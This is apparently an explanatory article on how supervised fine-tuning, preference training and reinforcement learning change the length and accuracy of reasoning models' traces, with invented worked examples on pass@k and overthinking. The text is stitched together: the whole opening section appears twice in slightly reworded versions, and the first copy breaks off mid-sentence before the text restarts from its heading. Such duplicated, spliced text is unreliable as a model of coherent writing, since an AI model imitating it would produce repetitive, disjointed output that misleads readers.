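# Whether preference and reinforcement training teach reasoning models to skip unneeded thinking or to reason better

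## How long a model thinks and how well it thinks

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate work, called a reasoning trace, before its final answer. A trace may include a plan, a calculation, a false start and a correction, and many products show the user only a summary of it, or nothing. Special markers usually separate the trace from the answer, but Raschka, in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, calls them cosmetic because a model trained without them would likely perform about as well. "Reasoning" here refers to a kind of text and doesn't imply that the model reasons as people do.

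Developers often train a reasoning model further, and afterwards its traces may be shorter, its answers more accurate, or both. A better score on a single benchmark could mean that the model reasons better or only that it has learned to stop sooner, and the score alone does not show which.

### Tokens, cost and time

Models read and write text in tokens, which are short strings of characters. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts one token of English at about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. A reasoning model may write from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens on one problem, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*.

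OpenAI and Anthropic both bill users for the reasoning trace at the same rate as the visible answer. At the $40 per million output tokens listed on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, a 500-token answer costs two cents without a trace, 22 cents with a 5,000-token trace and 82 cents with a 20,000-token one. A longer trace also means a longer wait, because the model produces tokens one at a time and the answer comes last.

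Longer reasoning also makes training more expensive. In reinforcement learning, the model writes complete attempts, called rollouts, and a program scores them. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, points out that a rollout can't be scored until it is finished, and that at scale, generating rollouts accounts for most of the cost. Developers therefore usually cap the length of a rollout. Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026), in *Budget Internalization*, explain that this cap is often below the length the model would otherwise use.

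A token budget is any such limit, in training or in testing, and an answer that the model has not reached by then counts as wrong. Ordinary users also face budgets, since a response can hit its limit before any visible text appears, and the user still pays for the trace. When a response runs out of room, Anthropic's *Steering thinking* suggests raising the limit if the response needed the reasoning, or lowering the model's effort setting if it was over-thought. Choosing between them requires knowing whether the missing thinking would have helped, and researchers face the same difficulty when they try to explain a better score.

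### The order of training

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model, continues the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model supplies the right name and then produces loosely related fragments of web text.

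Lambert divides what follows into three kinds of training. The usual order is:

1. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example responses token by token. For a reasoning model the examples include traces.
2. Preference training shows the model better and worse responses to the same prompt. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does this with pairs, making the preferred response relatively more likely.
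3. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers lets the model make its own attempts at, say, a mathematics problem, and rewards those whose final answer a program can confirm. A common version is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each attempt's score with the average of a group of attempts at the same question.

Reinforcement learning comes after SFT because it needs some attempts that are better than others. If eight rollouts all score zero, none is better than the group's average, and the model learns nothing from that question. According to Verma, SFT first brings the model to the point where some attempts succeed. The sequence can vary, though. Verma describes DeepSeek-R1, one of the first widely known reasoning models, as going through SFT and reinforcement learning twice, with the second round of SFT using the best outputs from the first round of reinforcement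 learning. Some developers leave out preference training where a program can check the answer.

Any claim about what training did is therefore about its effect on a particular model as it was just before that training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes a family of open models built from one pretrained line. The "Think" model, which writes traces, and the "Instruct" model, which answers without them, both went through three stages. The "RL-Zero" models went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning has to draw out the habit of working through a problem. The Think model already has this habit when reinforcement learning begins, and reinforcement learning can change how long the model goes on or how often it gets things right.

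A model described as "only pretrained" may already have been trained on thinking traces. Many developers now end pretraining with mid-training, a shorter run on selected text, and the Olmo 3 team included thinking traces in theirs. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) recommends using mid-training to install the basics and reinforcement learning to explore from there. The meaning of "base" also varies between papers. Ettinger and colleagues use it for a pretrained model, while Zavidnyi and colleagues use it for models that already wrote long traces before the training they studied.

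### Overthinking

Suppose a model has to add up the multiples of 3 between 1 and 20, and writes this invented trace:

> The multiples of 3 up to 20 are 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18. There are six of them. Together they come to 63. Wait, let me check that by pairing the ends. 3 and 18, 6 and 15, and 9 and 12 each make 21. Three times 21 is 63, which agrees. Let me try one more way. The sum is 3 times the sum of 1 to 6, so 3 times 21. That is 63 again.

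The model reaches the right answer in the third of nine sentences, then uses the other six to check it twice without changing it. This is overthinking, which means continuing to reason after doing so has stopped improving the answer.

*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) defines overthinking more strictly, as every step after the first correct one, and distinguishes two forms. Verbose overthinking wastes tokens without changing the answer, as in this example. Harmful overthinking replaces a correct answer with a wrong one, as would have happened here if the model had forgotten the pair 9 and 12 in its first check, found 42, and given that as its answer.

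The strict definition depends on the right answer, which the model doesn't have. If the first addition had come out as 60, the same two checks would have corrected it. Checking is reasonable for a model that sometimes makes mistakes, and it is often clear only afterwards whether a particular check was needed. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a procedure that goes through a trace sentence by sentence, extracts a candidate answer at each point and tests it. Answer emergence is the first point at which a correct answer can be read off and checked, which here is the third sentence. The paper uses that point as a boundary for analysis, without assuming that everything after it is redundant.

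### Scores under a budget

Researchers usually report accuracy as pass@1, the chance that one sampled answer is right. Because models sample their words partly at random, the same question can give different traces and answers, so researchers estimate pass@1 by averaging over several attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right.

Both depend on the budget. Here are four invented attempts by one model at one problem:

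| Attempt | Tokens written | Final answer | Score with 4,000 tokens | Score with 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | right | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3,000 | wrong | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 6,000 | right | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 9,000 | right | 0 | 1 |

The same model on the same problem has a pass@1 of 25% with a budget of 4,000 tokens and 75% with a budget of 10,000. Pass@4 is 100% with either budget, since at least one of the four attempts succeeds. For values of k in between, the estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where n is the number of attempts, c is the number that are right, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. At 4,000 tokens, pass@2 is therefore 1 − 3/6, or 50%.

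On a second hypothetical problem, the model finishes all four attempts within 3,000 tokens and gets every one wrong. Averaged over the two problems, pass@1 is 12.5% at the small budget and 37.5% at the large one, while pass@4 is 50% at both.

### Four explanations of a better score

Suppose someone trains this model further, tests it again with 4,000 tokens, and finds that pass@1 has doubled from 12.5% to 25%. There are at least four possible explanations, and they imply different results when the model has ample tokens, meaning a budget within which even the starting model nearly always finishes.

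The trained model may be skipping thinking that it did not need. Suppose the right answer in attempts 3 and 4 had emerged after 3,500 and 5,000 tokens, and the rest was rechecking. If the trained model stops at those points, attempt 3 fits within 4,000 tokens and the score at that limit doubles. With 10,000 tokens, the trained model gets the same three attempts right as before but uses fewer tokens. This explanation predicts shorter traces, and equal accuracy when tokens are ample.

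A second possibility is that the model has learned to fit its answer into the budget, regardless of what it leaves out. Under the reward that Zavidnyi and colleagues describe, an attempt that reaches the cap without an answer scores zero, even if its work was sound up to that point. This training favours anything that produces an answer in time, which can include skipping steps that a hard problem needs. Suppose all four attempts at the first problem now end before 4,000 tokens, two right and two wrong. With 10,000 tokens, the starting model scores higher than the trained one, which still stops early and so doesn't benefit from the larger budget. The gain from training should therefore shrink as the budget grows, and it may turn into a loss. If the model dropped only unneeded steps, this explanation predicts the same results as the first, and I doubt there is a clear boundary between the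 two.

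## How long a model thinks and how well it thinks

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate work, called a reasoning trace, before its final answer. The trace may include a plan, a calculation, a false start and a correction. In many products, the user sees only a summary of it, or nothing. Special markers usually separate the trace from the answer, but Raschka calls them cosmetic in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* because a model trained without them would likely perform about as well. "Reasoning" here refers to the intermediate text and does not imply that the model reasons as people do.

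Developers often train a reasoning model further, and afterwards its traces may be shorter, its answers more accurate, or both. A better score on a single benchmark does not show whether the model has learned to reason better or only to stop sooner.

### Tokens, cost and time

Models read and write text in tokens, which are short strings of characters. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts one token of English at about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. A reasoning model may write from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens on one problem, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*.

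Users pay for the reasoning trace as well as the visible answer. OpenAI bills both as output, and Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes the same rule. At the $40 per million output tokens listed on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, a 500-token answer costs 2 cents without a trace, 22 cents with a 5,000-token trace and 82 cents with a 20,000-token one. A longer trace also delays the answer, because the model produces tokens one after another and the answer comes last.

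Longer reasoning also makes training more expensive. In reinforcement learning, the model writes complete attempts, called rollouts, and a program scores them. Verma (2026) points out in *What Broke & Why* that a rollout can't be scored until it is finished, and that at scale, generating rollouts accounts for most of the cost. Developers therefore usually cap the length of rollouts. Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Budget Internalization* that this cap is often below the length the model could otherwise use.

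A token budget is a limit on how many tokens a model can generate, in training or in testing. If the model hasn't answered by the time it reaches the limit, the attempt counts as wrong. Ordinary users run into these limits too. A response can reach its limit before any visible text appears, and the user still pays for the reasoning. Anthropic suggests raising the limit if the response needed that reasoning, or lowering the effort setting if the model was overthinking. To choose between them, users need to know whether the missing thinking would have helped. Researchers have the same problem when they try to explain why a model's score improved.

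### The order of training

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, prompted with the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model supplies the right name and then drifts into loosely related fragments of web text.

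Lambert divides what follows into three kinds of training. The usual order is:

1. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example responses token by token. For a reasoning model the examples include traces.
2. Preference training shows the model better and worse responses to the same prompt. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does this with pairs, making the preferred response relatively more likely.
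3. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers lets the model make its own attempts at, say, a mathematics problem, and rewards those whose final answer a program can confirm. A common version is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each attempt's score with the average of a group of attempts at the same question.

SFT usually comes first because reinforcement learning needs some attempts that are better than others. If eight rollouts for a question all score zero, none beats the group's average, and the model learns nothing from that question. According to Verma, SFT first trains the model until some attempts succeed. The order can vary. DeepSeek-R1, one of the first widely known reasoning models, went through SFT and then reinforcement learning twice, and its second round of SFT used the best outputs from the first round of reinforcement learning. Developers often skip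 preference training when a program can check the answer.

Any claim about what training did is therefore a claim about a particular starting model, meaning the model just before that training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models built from one pretrained line. The "Think" model writes traces and went through all three stages. The "Instruct" model had the same kinds of training but answers without a trace. The "RL-Zero" models went straight to reinforcement learning, which has to draw out the habit of working through a problem. The Think model already has that habit when reinforcement learning begins, and the training can change how long it reasons or how often it gets things right.

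A model described as "only pretrained" may already have trained on thinking traces. Many developers now add mid-training, a shorter run on selected text after the main pretraining, and the Olmo 3 team deliberately included thinking traces in theirs. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) similarly recommends using mid-training to teach the basics and reinforcement learning to explore from there. Papers also differ in what they call a "base" model. Ettinger and colleagues use the term for a pretrained model, while Zavidnyi and colleagues use it for models that already wrote long traces before the training under study.

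### Overthinking

Suppose a model has to add up the multiples of 3 between 1 and 20, and writes this invented trace:

> The multiples of 3 up to 20 are 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18. They add up to 63. Wait, let me check that by pairing the ends. 3 and 18, 6 and 15, and 9 and 12 each make 21, and three times 21 is 63, which agrees. Let me try one more way. The sum is 3 times the sum of 1 to 6, which is 3 times 21, or 63 again.

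The model reaches the right answer in the third of nine sentences, then uses the other six to check it twice without changing anything. This is overthinking, which means continuing to reason after it has stopped improving the answer.

*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) uses a stricter definition that counts every step after the model first reaches the correct answer as overthinking. It distinguishes verbose overthinking, which wastes tokens but doesn't change the answer, as in this example, from harmful overthinking, in which the model abandons a correct answer. That would have happened here if the model had left out the pair 9 and 12 in its first check, gotten 42, and given that as its final answer.

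The strict definition requires the correct answer, which the model does not have. If the first addition had come out as 60, the same two checks could have caught the error. Checking is reasonable for a model that sometimes makes mistakes, and it is often clear only afterwards whether a particular check was needed. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) goes through a trace sentence by sentence, extracts a candidate answer at each point and tests it. Answer emergence is the first point at which the test succeeds, which in this example is the third sentence. The paper uses that point as a boundary for analysis but does not assume that everything after it is redundant.

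### Scores under a budget

Researchers usually report accuracy as pass@1, the chance that one sampled answer is right. Because models generate text partly at random, the same question can produce different traces and answers, so researchers estimate pass@1 by averaging over several attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right.

Both depend on the budget. Here are four invented attempts by one model at one problem:

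| Attempt | Tokens written | Final answer | Score with 4,000 tokens | Score with 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | right | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3,000 | wrong | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 6,000 | right | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 9,000 | right | 0 | 1 |

For the same model on the same problem, pass@1 is 25% with a budget of 4,000 tokens and 75% with 10,000. Pass@4 is 100% with both budgets, since at least one of the four attempts succeeds. If c of n attempts are right, the estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. At 4,000 tokens, one of the four attempts is right, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%.

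If the benchmark also includes a second problem, on which the model finishes all four attempts within 3,000 tokens and gets every one wrong, average pass@1 is 12.5% at the small budget and 37.5% at the large one. Average pass@4 is 50% at both.

### Four explanations of a better score

If further training doubles this model's pass@1 with a 4,000-token budget, from 12.5% to 25%, there are at least four possible explanations. They predict different results when the model has ample tokens, meaning a budget within which both the starting model and the trained one nearly always finish.

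The model may skip thinking that it did not need. Suppose that in attempts 3 and 4 it had reached the right answer after 3,500 and 5,000 tokens and spent the rest rechecking. If the trained model stops at those points, attempt 3 fits within a 4,000-token limit and the score at that limit doubles. With a limit of 10,000 tokens, the trained model gets the same three attempts right as before but uses fewer tokens. Accuracy with ample tokens should stay the same.

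The model may instead have learned to fit its answer into the budget, regardless of what it leaves out. Under the reward that Zavidnyi and colleagues describe, an attempt that reaches the cap without an answer scores zero, even if its work up to that point was sound. This reward favours answering in time, which can mean dropping steps that a hard problem needs. Suppose all four attempts at the first problem now end before 4,000 tokens, two right and two wrong. A larger budget no longer helps, because the model stops early anyway, while the starting model with 10,000 tokens scores higher. The gain over the starting model should therefore shrink as the budget grows, and it may turn into a loss. If all the dropped text was unneeded, this explanation makes the same prediction as skipping, and the two can't be cleanly separated.

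The third explanation, which researchers call sharpening, is that training makes the model more reliable. The starting model can already solve the first problem but sometimes makes mistakes, and training makes it use the successful approach more often. Attempt 2 is now correct, though no shorter than before. The gain remains with a large budget of 10,000 tokens, where the model now gets all four attempts right instead of three. Pass@4 does not change, because the model could already solve the problem on some tries.

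Finally, the model may have learned reasoning steps it lacked before. Every attempt at the second problem used to fail, and now one in four succeeds. Pass@1 with ample tokens rises in this case too, and so does pass@4.

| What training did | Pass@1, 4,000 tokens | Pass@1, 10,000 tokens | Pass@4, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting model) | 12.5% | 37.5% | 50% |
| Skipped unneeded thinking | 25% | 37.5% | 50% |
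| Fitted the answer into the budget | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Used existing steps more reliably | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Gained new steps | 25% | 50% | 100% |

Real figures are less tidy than these. A model that solves a problem once in twenty tries will fail four tries in a row 81% of the time, so a first success after training may be luck. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) divides the measurable part of a gain into finishing, reliability and reach. It counts a problem as unsolved by the starting model only if the model finished eight attempts and got all of them wrong. Even then, a problem the model solves once in twenty tries would be counted as unsolved about two-thirds of the time. The explanations can also all be true within one benchmark, each for different problems.

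Therefore, a model that keeps the same accuracy with fewer tokens may have learned to skip unneeded thinking, but there are other explanations. A model that fits its answers into a budget will show the same result if the test problems are easy enough to solve with less reasoning. So will a model that fails some hard problems by stopping early but solves as many others by making fewer mistakes. *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* (Carlon, Ginis and Algaba, 2026) makes the related point that the usual graph of final accuracy against trace length cannot show whether a model has a better answer after a given amount of reasoning or simply stops sooner.

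Higher accuracy is no easier to interpret. All four explanations predict it when the token budget is tight. When tokens are ample, it suggests that the model has become more reliable or learned new steps, but skipping can still raise accuracy where the extra thinking was harmful. For example, a model that used to change its correct answer of 63 to 42 will score better if it learns to stop at the third sentence, even though its arithmetic hasn't improved.

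## Supervised fine-tuning on long and short reasoning

During SFT, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position in an example response, and training raises the probability of the token that actually comes next. For a question x and an example response with tokens y₁ to y_T, training minimizes this loss:

loss = −Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1 to T

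P is the probability the model assigns to the example's next token, given the question and the example so far. If the model assigns a token a probability of 90%, that token adds 0.11 to the loss. At 10%, it adds 2.3.

The formula includes neither the correctness of the answer nor the length of the response. Developers can choose correct or short examples beforehand, but the loss then counts every token in them equally. In the invented trace that adds up the multiples of 3, the two rechecks take up more text than the addition, so they contribute more terms to the loss, while the marker that ends the trace contributes one. A model trained on many such traces learns both to add and to check its work twice.

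*Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* (2026) shows that the length of a model's reasoning can closely follow the length of its training examples. Student models trained on full traces for grade-school mathematics problems wrote 189 tokens on average, while those trained on traces with 30% of the tokens pruned wrote 134. Models also pick up reasoning habits from the traces. *Ministral 3* (2026), a developer's report on a family of small models, describes adding more long traces to the SFT data of a chat model. The model's scores on science and mathematics benchmarks rose, but it began to reflect and backtrack excessively.

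### Long traces from a stronger teacher

Long examples often come from a larger reasoning model, and training a smaller student model on them is called distillation. In *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that such students often fail to stop. After a student with 1.5 billion parameters was trained on long traces from DeepSeek-R1, over 60% of its wrong answers were cases where it repeated the same text until it reached the length limit. One response contains the word "wait" 577 times. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to the training loss, which gives the end marker no more weight than any other token even though it appears only once per example.

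Short examples can teach a weak student model to end its reasoning trace without teaching it to stop only when it has solved the problem. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) describes small Qwen3 models that first learned to write traces from 5,878 short solutions. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, ended its trace 61% of the time, but only 4% of those traces had a correct answer. The 4-billion-parameter model stopped about as often and was right in 52% of those cases.

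Training on long traces can still raise a student model's accuracy a great deal, and may teach it ways of working that it lacked. To test whether the checking in the traces is responsible, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, began by measuring how often checking changes the answer. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks and used another language model to find every line that put forward a candidate answer. They defined a reflection as the text between one candidate and the next. Over 90% of reflections confirmed the previous answer, right or wrong, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first candidate took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and added 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy.

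Kang and colleagues then varied the amount of reflection in SFT examples. They took correct traces that reached the right answer more than six times and cut them after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. All six datasets had 28 million tokens, so the one with the most reflection covered only about half as many questions as the one with the least. Even so, models trained on it scored 4.05 points higher on average. Nearly all of the gain, 3.75 points, came from more accurate first answers. These models also wrote 5,636 more tokens of reflection per response, but reflection after the first answer contributed only 0.3 points of the gain.

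Training on examples of successful correction did not make the models better at correcting themselves either. In a second experiment, the share of training traces in which a wrong answer became right ranged from none to all. For Llama 3.1 8B, the chance that a wrong candidate answer was followed by a right one was 5.0% after training on no such traces and 5.3% after training on only such traces. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.1% and 3.6%. Accuracy barely differed between the datasets, although SFT on any of them raised Llama's accuracy from 7.9% to above 25%.

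Training on text can therefore help a model even if writing that text does little to improve its answers. Kang and colleagues suggest that repeated checks show the student several routes through the same problem, though they did not test that explanation. They also found that most of the accuracy gain was already present in the first answer, and that the extra length came after it. This complicates the usual reading that when a model's responses become longer and more accurate, the added length explains the added accuracy.

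### Traces shortened by an editor

*Compress-Distill* (Griot, Scotti and Abraham, 2026) shortened reasoning traces before training students on them. Two large teachers each produced about 283,000 correct traces, and two other models were asked to rewrite them while keeping the essential steps. The rewritten traces were between 9% and 21% of the original length. Students trained on them wrote 3 to 19 times less, but every student was more accurate when trained on the original traces, whichever teacher wrote them. A 9-billion-parameter student scored 86.6% after full fine-tuning on one teacher's original traces, and 83.4% or 81.7% on the rewritten versions, depending on which model rewrote them.

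Differences in how often students finished within the 8,192-token cap cannot explain that gap. Students trained on the original traces hit the cap more often in most comparisons, which counted against them, but they still scored higher. The rewriting must therefore have removed something that helped students solve problems. It still kept more of the useful reasoning than simply cutting the original traces to the same length, which usually gave equal or lower accuracy, especially with smaller students. Removing the trace altogether was worse. After full fine-tuning on answers alone, the 9-billion-parameter student ran to the cap on 99.9% of questions, so training on very short examples had not taught it to stop.

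Which steps are removed from a reasoning trace matters as much as how many. *Can Pruning Improve Reasoning?* (2025) reports that training on traces without their verification steps raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 57.0% to 63.0%, while heavy pruning of the core reasoning hurt performance. This seems to contradict Kang and colleagues, who found that more checking in the examples was better. The starting models may explain the difference. Kang and colleagues trained ordinary chat models that had not yet learned long reasoning, while the pruning study started with a reasoning model, which may have had little to gain from more examples of checking.

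### The model's own shortest correct traces

A reasoning model can also generate its own training examples. *Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes sampling several solutions to each question and keeping the shortest correct one. Because solutions are compared only with others for the same question, harder questions stay in the data even though their solutions are longer. Training on the model's own solutions should also disturb its abilities less.

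Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, took this further by replacing the examples as the model changed. At each step, the current model generates eight responses per question, a program keeps the correct ones of at most 3,500 tokens, and the model trains on those with a version of the SFT loss. This is a simplified form of reinforcement learning. If a response earns 1 for being correct within the limit and 0 otherwise, and training weights each response by that reward, responses that earn 0 contribute nothing and the rest contribute an ordinary SFT update.

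For a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, average output length over five mathematics benchmarks fell nearly 80%, from 10,178 tokens to 2,186, while average accuracy rose from 59.0% to 59.9%. This small gain is not very reliable, because accuracy rose from 25.3% to 30.7% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, but fell from 26.0% to 23.3% on the 2025 one. Pass@k was almost unchanged, at 73.5% before and 73.6% after, so there is little sign that the model learned to solve new problems. A 7-billion-parameter model's outputs became 70% shorter, and its average accuracy fell from 73.3% to 72.8%.

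Fresh examples were important. When Zhao and colleagues generated a larger dataset at once and trained on it before sampling again, the 7-billion-parameter model's responses became only modestly shorter and it lost substantial accuracy. Zhao and colleagues divided each response's loss by the length of the longest response in the batch. Dividing by the response's own length instead gives the tokens of short responses extra weight, and it caused both length and accuracy to fall to nearly zero after about 250 steps.

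These results do not show which part of the trace disappeared, but *Concise-9B* (Lorup, 2026) measured this after two rounds of SFT on mostly the shortest correct samples from Qwen3.5-9B. On 8,983 test problems, the trained model used 34% fewer tokens than the starting model, and its accuracy was 82.0%, compared with 82.2%. Lorup interrupted a copy of each trace every 2,048 tokens and made the model answer. The answer counts as fixed once a forced answer and all later ones match the final answer. More than half of the starting model's thinking came after that point, and this part accounted for 86% of the reduction in tokens.

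The remaining 14% came from reasoning before the answer was fixed. On 1,276 hard problems, Lorup compared the trained model's answers with those the starting model would have given at the same lengths. The trained model was right on 64 more problems, or 45 more after an adjustment for the difference between a natural ending and a forced answer, so it was reaching some answers with less reasoning as well as stopping sooner. But with room for 80,000 tokens, it solved 25 fewer of the hard problems than the starting model, 15 of them in competition mathematics, so some of the long reasoning it had given up was useful.

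The savings also depend on the starting model. The same recipe shortened Olmo-3-7B-Think's outputs by only 1% to 4%, probably because that model was already concise and its shortest correct samples were not much shorter than the rest.

### Correct examples that made models worse

Fine-tuning a model on short, correct responses that it wrote itself can still seriously damage its reasoning. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has seen extra information, such as the solution. They built two sets of 800 correct responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The model wrote one set unaided, at about 12,000 tokens per response, and the other with a solution in its prompt, at about 2,000. They then fine-tuned the model on each set and tested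 it without solutions in the prompt.

| Accuracy | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 54.8% | 37.9% | 89.1% | 92.2% |
| SFT on unaided responses | 51.0% | 40.0% | 87.7% | 90.9% |
| SFT on solution-guided responses | 20.2% | 12.7% | 57.0% | 65.5% |

Kim and colleagues attribute the damage to the loss of words that express uncertainty, such as "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps". In a separate sample of 100 problems, unaided responses contained 182.5 of these words on average and solution-guided ones 8.8. Length explains only part of that difference, because the rate per thousand tokens also fell, from about 14 to under 5. A model that is shown the solution has little reason to express doubt, and the student learns to write just as confidently even though it has to work without the solution.

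The SFT comparison alone cannot show that the missing words caused the fall, because the guided traces were also much shorter and could skip steps that the solution supplied. Kim and colleagues therefore ran reinforcement learning that directly penalized ten such words. Responses became shorter and accuracy fell, though by less than under self-distillation. This supports their explanation, but penalizing "wait" and "check" may also discourage the checking that usually follows them. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) similarly found that a teacher with access to the solution discouraged "But wait" even in an attempt that was heading for a wrong answer.

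Brevity does less harm when the tasks are narrow. Kim and colleagues point to a chemistry dataset with only six main types of question, on which self-distillation shortened responses and raised scores. The short traces in Zhao's and Lorup's work also differ from the harmful ones in that the model found them without seeing a solution, so it could reason the same way at test time.

Imitating another model carries a similar risk when the student is already good. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) started with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which scored 94.0% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. SFT on another model's solutions lowered its score to 87.6%, while DPO left it at 94.2% and GRPO on the model's own attempts left it at 93.7%. Errors in the solutions were not the main cause of the drop, because SFT on only the correct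 ones gave about the same result. On a harder competition, the SFT model's correct solutions were short and contained no verification steps, while all nine of the DPO model's correct solutions included verification.

The comparison does not show that DPO is the better training method. DPO used a learning rate ten times smaller and about 40 times fewer training rows, so it may have preserved accuracy partly by changing the model less. The competition had only 30 problems, and DPO scored 30.0% in one measurement and 13.3% in another. Nikolich and colleagues also compared the changes to the models' weights by cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The similarity between SFT and GRPO on the model's own attempts was 0.025. But two SFT runs with different random seeds had a similarity as low as 0.07 and still behaved alike, so the direction of a weight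 change is weak evidence on its own of what a model has learned.

### One loss for stopping and reasoning

Brown, Fu and Russell (2026), in *Settle*, show why SFT affects stopping and reasoning together. Let p be the model's probability of ending its trace at some point, and q its probability of writing the example's next token if it continues. The example's token then has probability (1 − p)q, and its loss splits in two:

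−log((1 − p)q) = −log(1 − p) − log q

The first term trains the model to continue, and the second teaches it what to write. At the end of the trace, the loss is −log p, which trains the model to stop. Shortening an example therefore moves the stopping point earlier and removes text from which the model might have learned to reason.

Brown and colleagues tried to teach Qwen3-4B when to stop reasoning without changing how it reasons. They cut each of the model's own traces at the point after which its answer no longer changed, and trained one version on the cut traces with ordinary SFT. For a second version, they used the same traces to train only the decision to stop, with a penalty that kept the model's other predictions close to the starting model's. Both versions averaged about 2,350 tokens on MATH-500, roughly half the starting model's length. The SFT version scored 87.5% and the second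 version 93.6%, close to the starting model's 93.9%.

Stopping early on average was therefore compatible with nearly full accuracy, so something else caused SFT's six-point loss. SFT may have changed the reasoning itself, or stopped too soon on hard problems and too late on easy ones. When Brown and colleagues added to SFT a strong penalty for departing from the starting model, accuracy recovered to 93.0%, but length rose to 3,884 tokens.

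SFT can clearly teach a model to stop sooner, and the safest training examples so far are short solutions that the model generated itself. SFT can also improve reasoning, most visibly in models that have not yet learned to reason at length. Measuring how much of each a model has learned requires a further test, such as forcing it to answer partway through a trace, as Lorup did, or comparing it with a model trained only on when to stop.

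## Preference training with DPO

SFT trains a model to imitate responses, while DPO trains it to favor a preferred response over a rejected one. What the model learns from DPO therefore depends on whether the two responses differ in length, correctness or both.

### What the loss rewards

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from an older method in which developers first train a separate scoring model and then use reinforcement learning to raise its scores. They showed that the scoring model is unnecessary. The derivation has four steps:

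1. Give each response y to a question x a score r(x, y), and assume that a judge prefers response A to response B with probability σ(r_A − r_B). The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability, and equal scores give 50%.
2. Look for the model with the highest average score, minus a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model. A constant β sets the size of the penalty. The reference is usually the starting model.
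3. That best model gives each response the probability P(y|x) = P_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the score gives r(x, y) = β log(P(y|x) / P_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).
4. Put this score back into step 1. Z(x) is the same for both responses, so it cancels out.

For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, this gives:

gap = β [log(P(y⁺|x) / P_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(P(y⁻|x) / P_ref(y⁻|x))]

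loss = −log σ(gap)

Before training, the model and the reference are identical, so the gap is 0 and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls as the gap grows. Its gradient, which determines each training update, is:

gradient = −β σ(−gap) [∇log P(y⁺|x) − ∇log P(y⁻|x)]

Each gradient step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor σ(−gap) scales the step. It is 0.5 at the start, 0.27 when the gap reaches 1, and below 0.01 when the gap reaches 5, so a pair that the model already separates well has almost no further effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this factor could make the model degenerate. Ordinary SFT has no such factor, which may help explain why DPO often does less damage to a model's other abilities.

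### How the gap can widen

The gap depends only on how far the two log-probabilities have moved from the reference. With β at 0.1, very different changes give the same loss:

| Change in preferred response's log-probability | Change in rejected response's log-probability | Gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| +5 | −5 | 1 | 0.31 |
| 0 | −10 | 1 | 0.31 |
| −10 | −20 | 1 | 0.31 |

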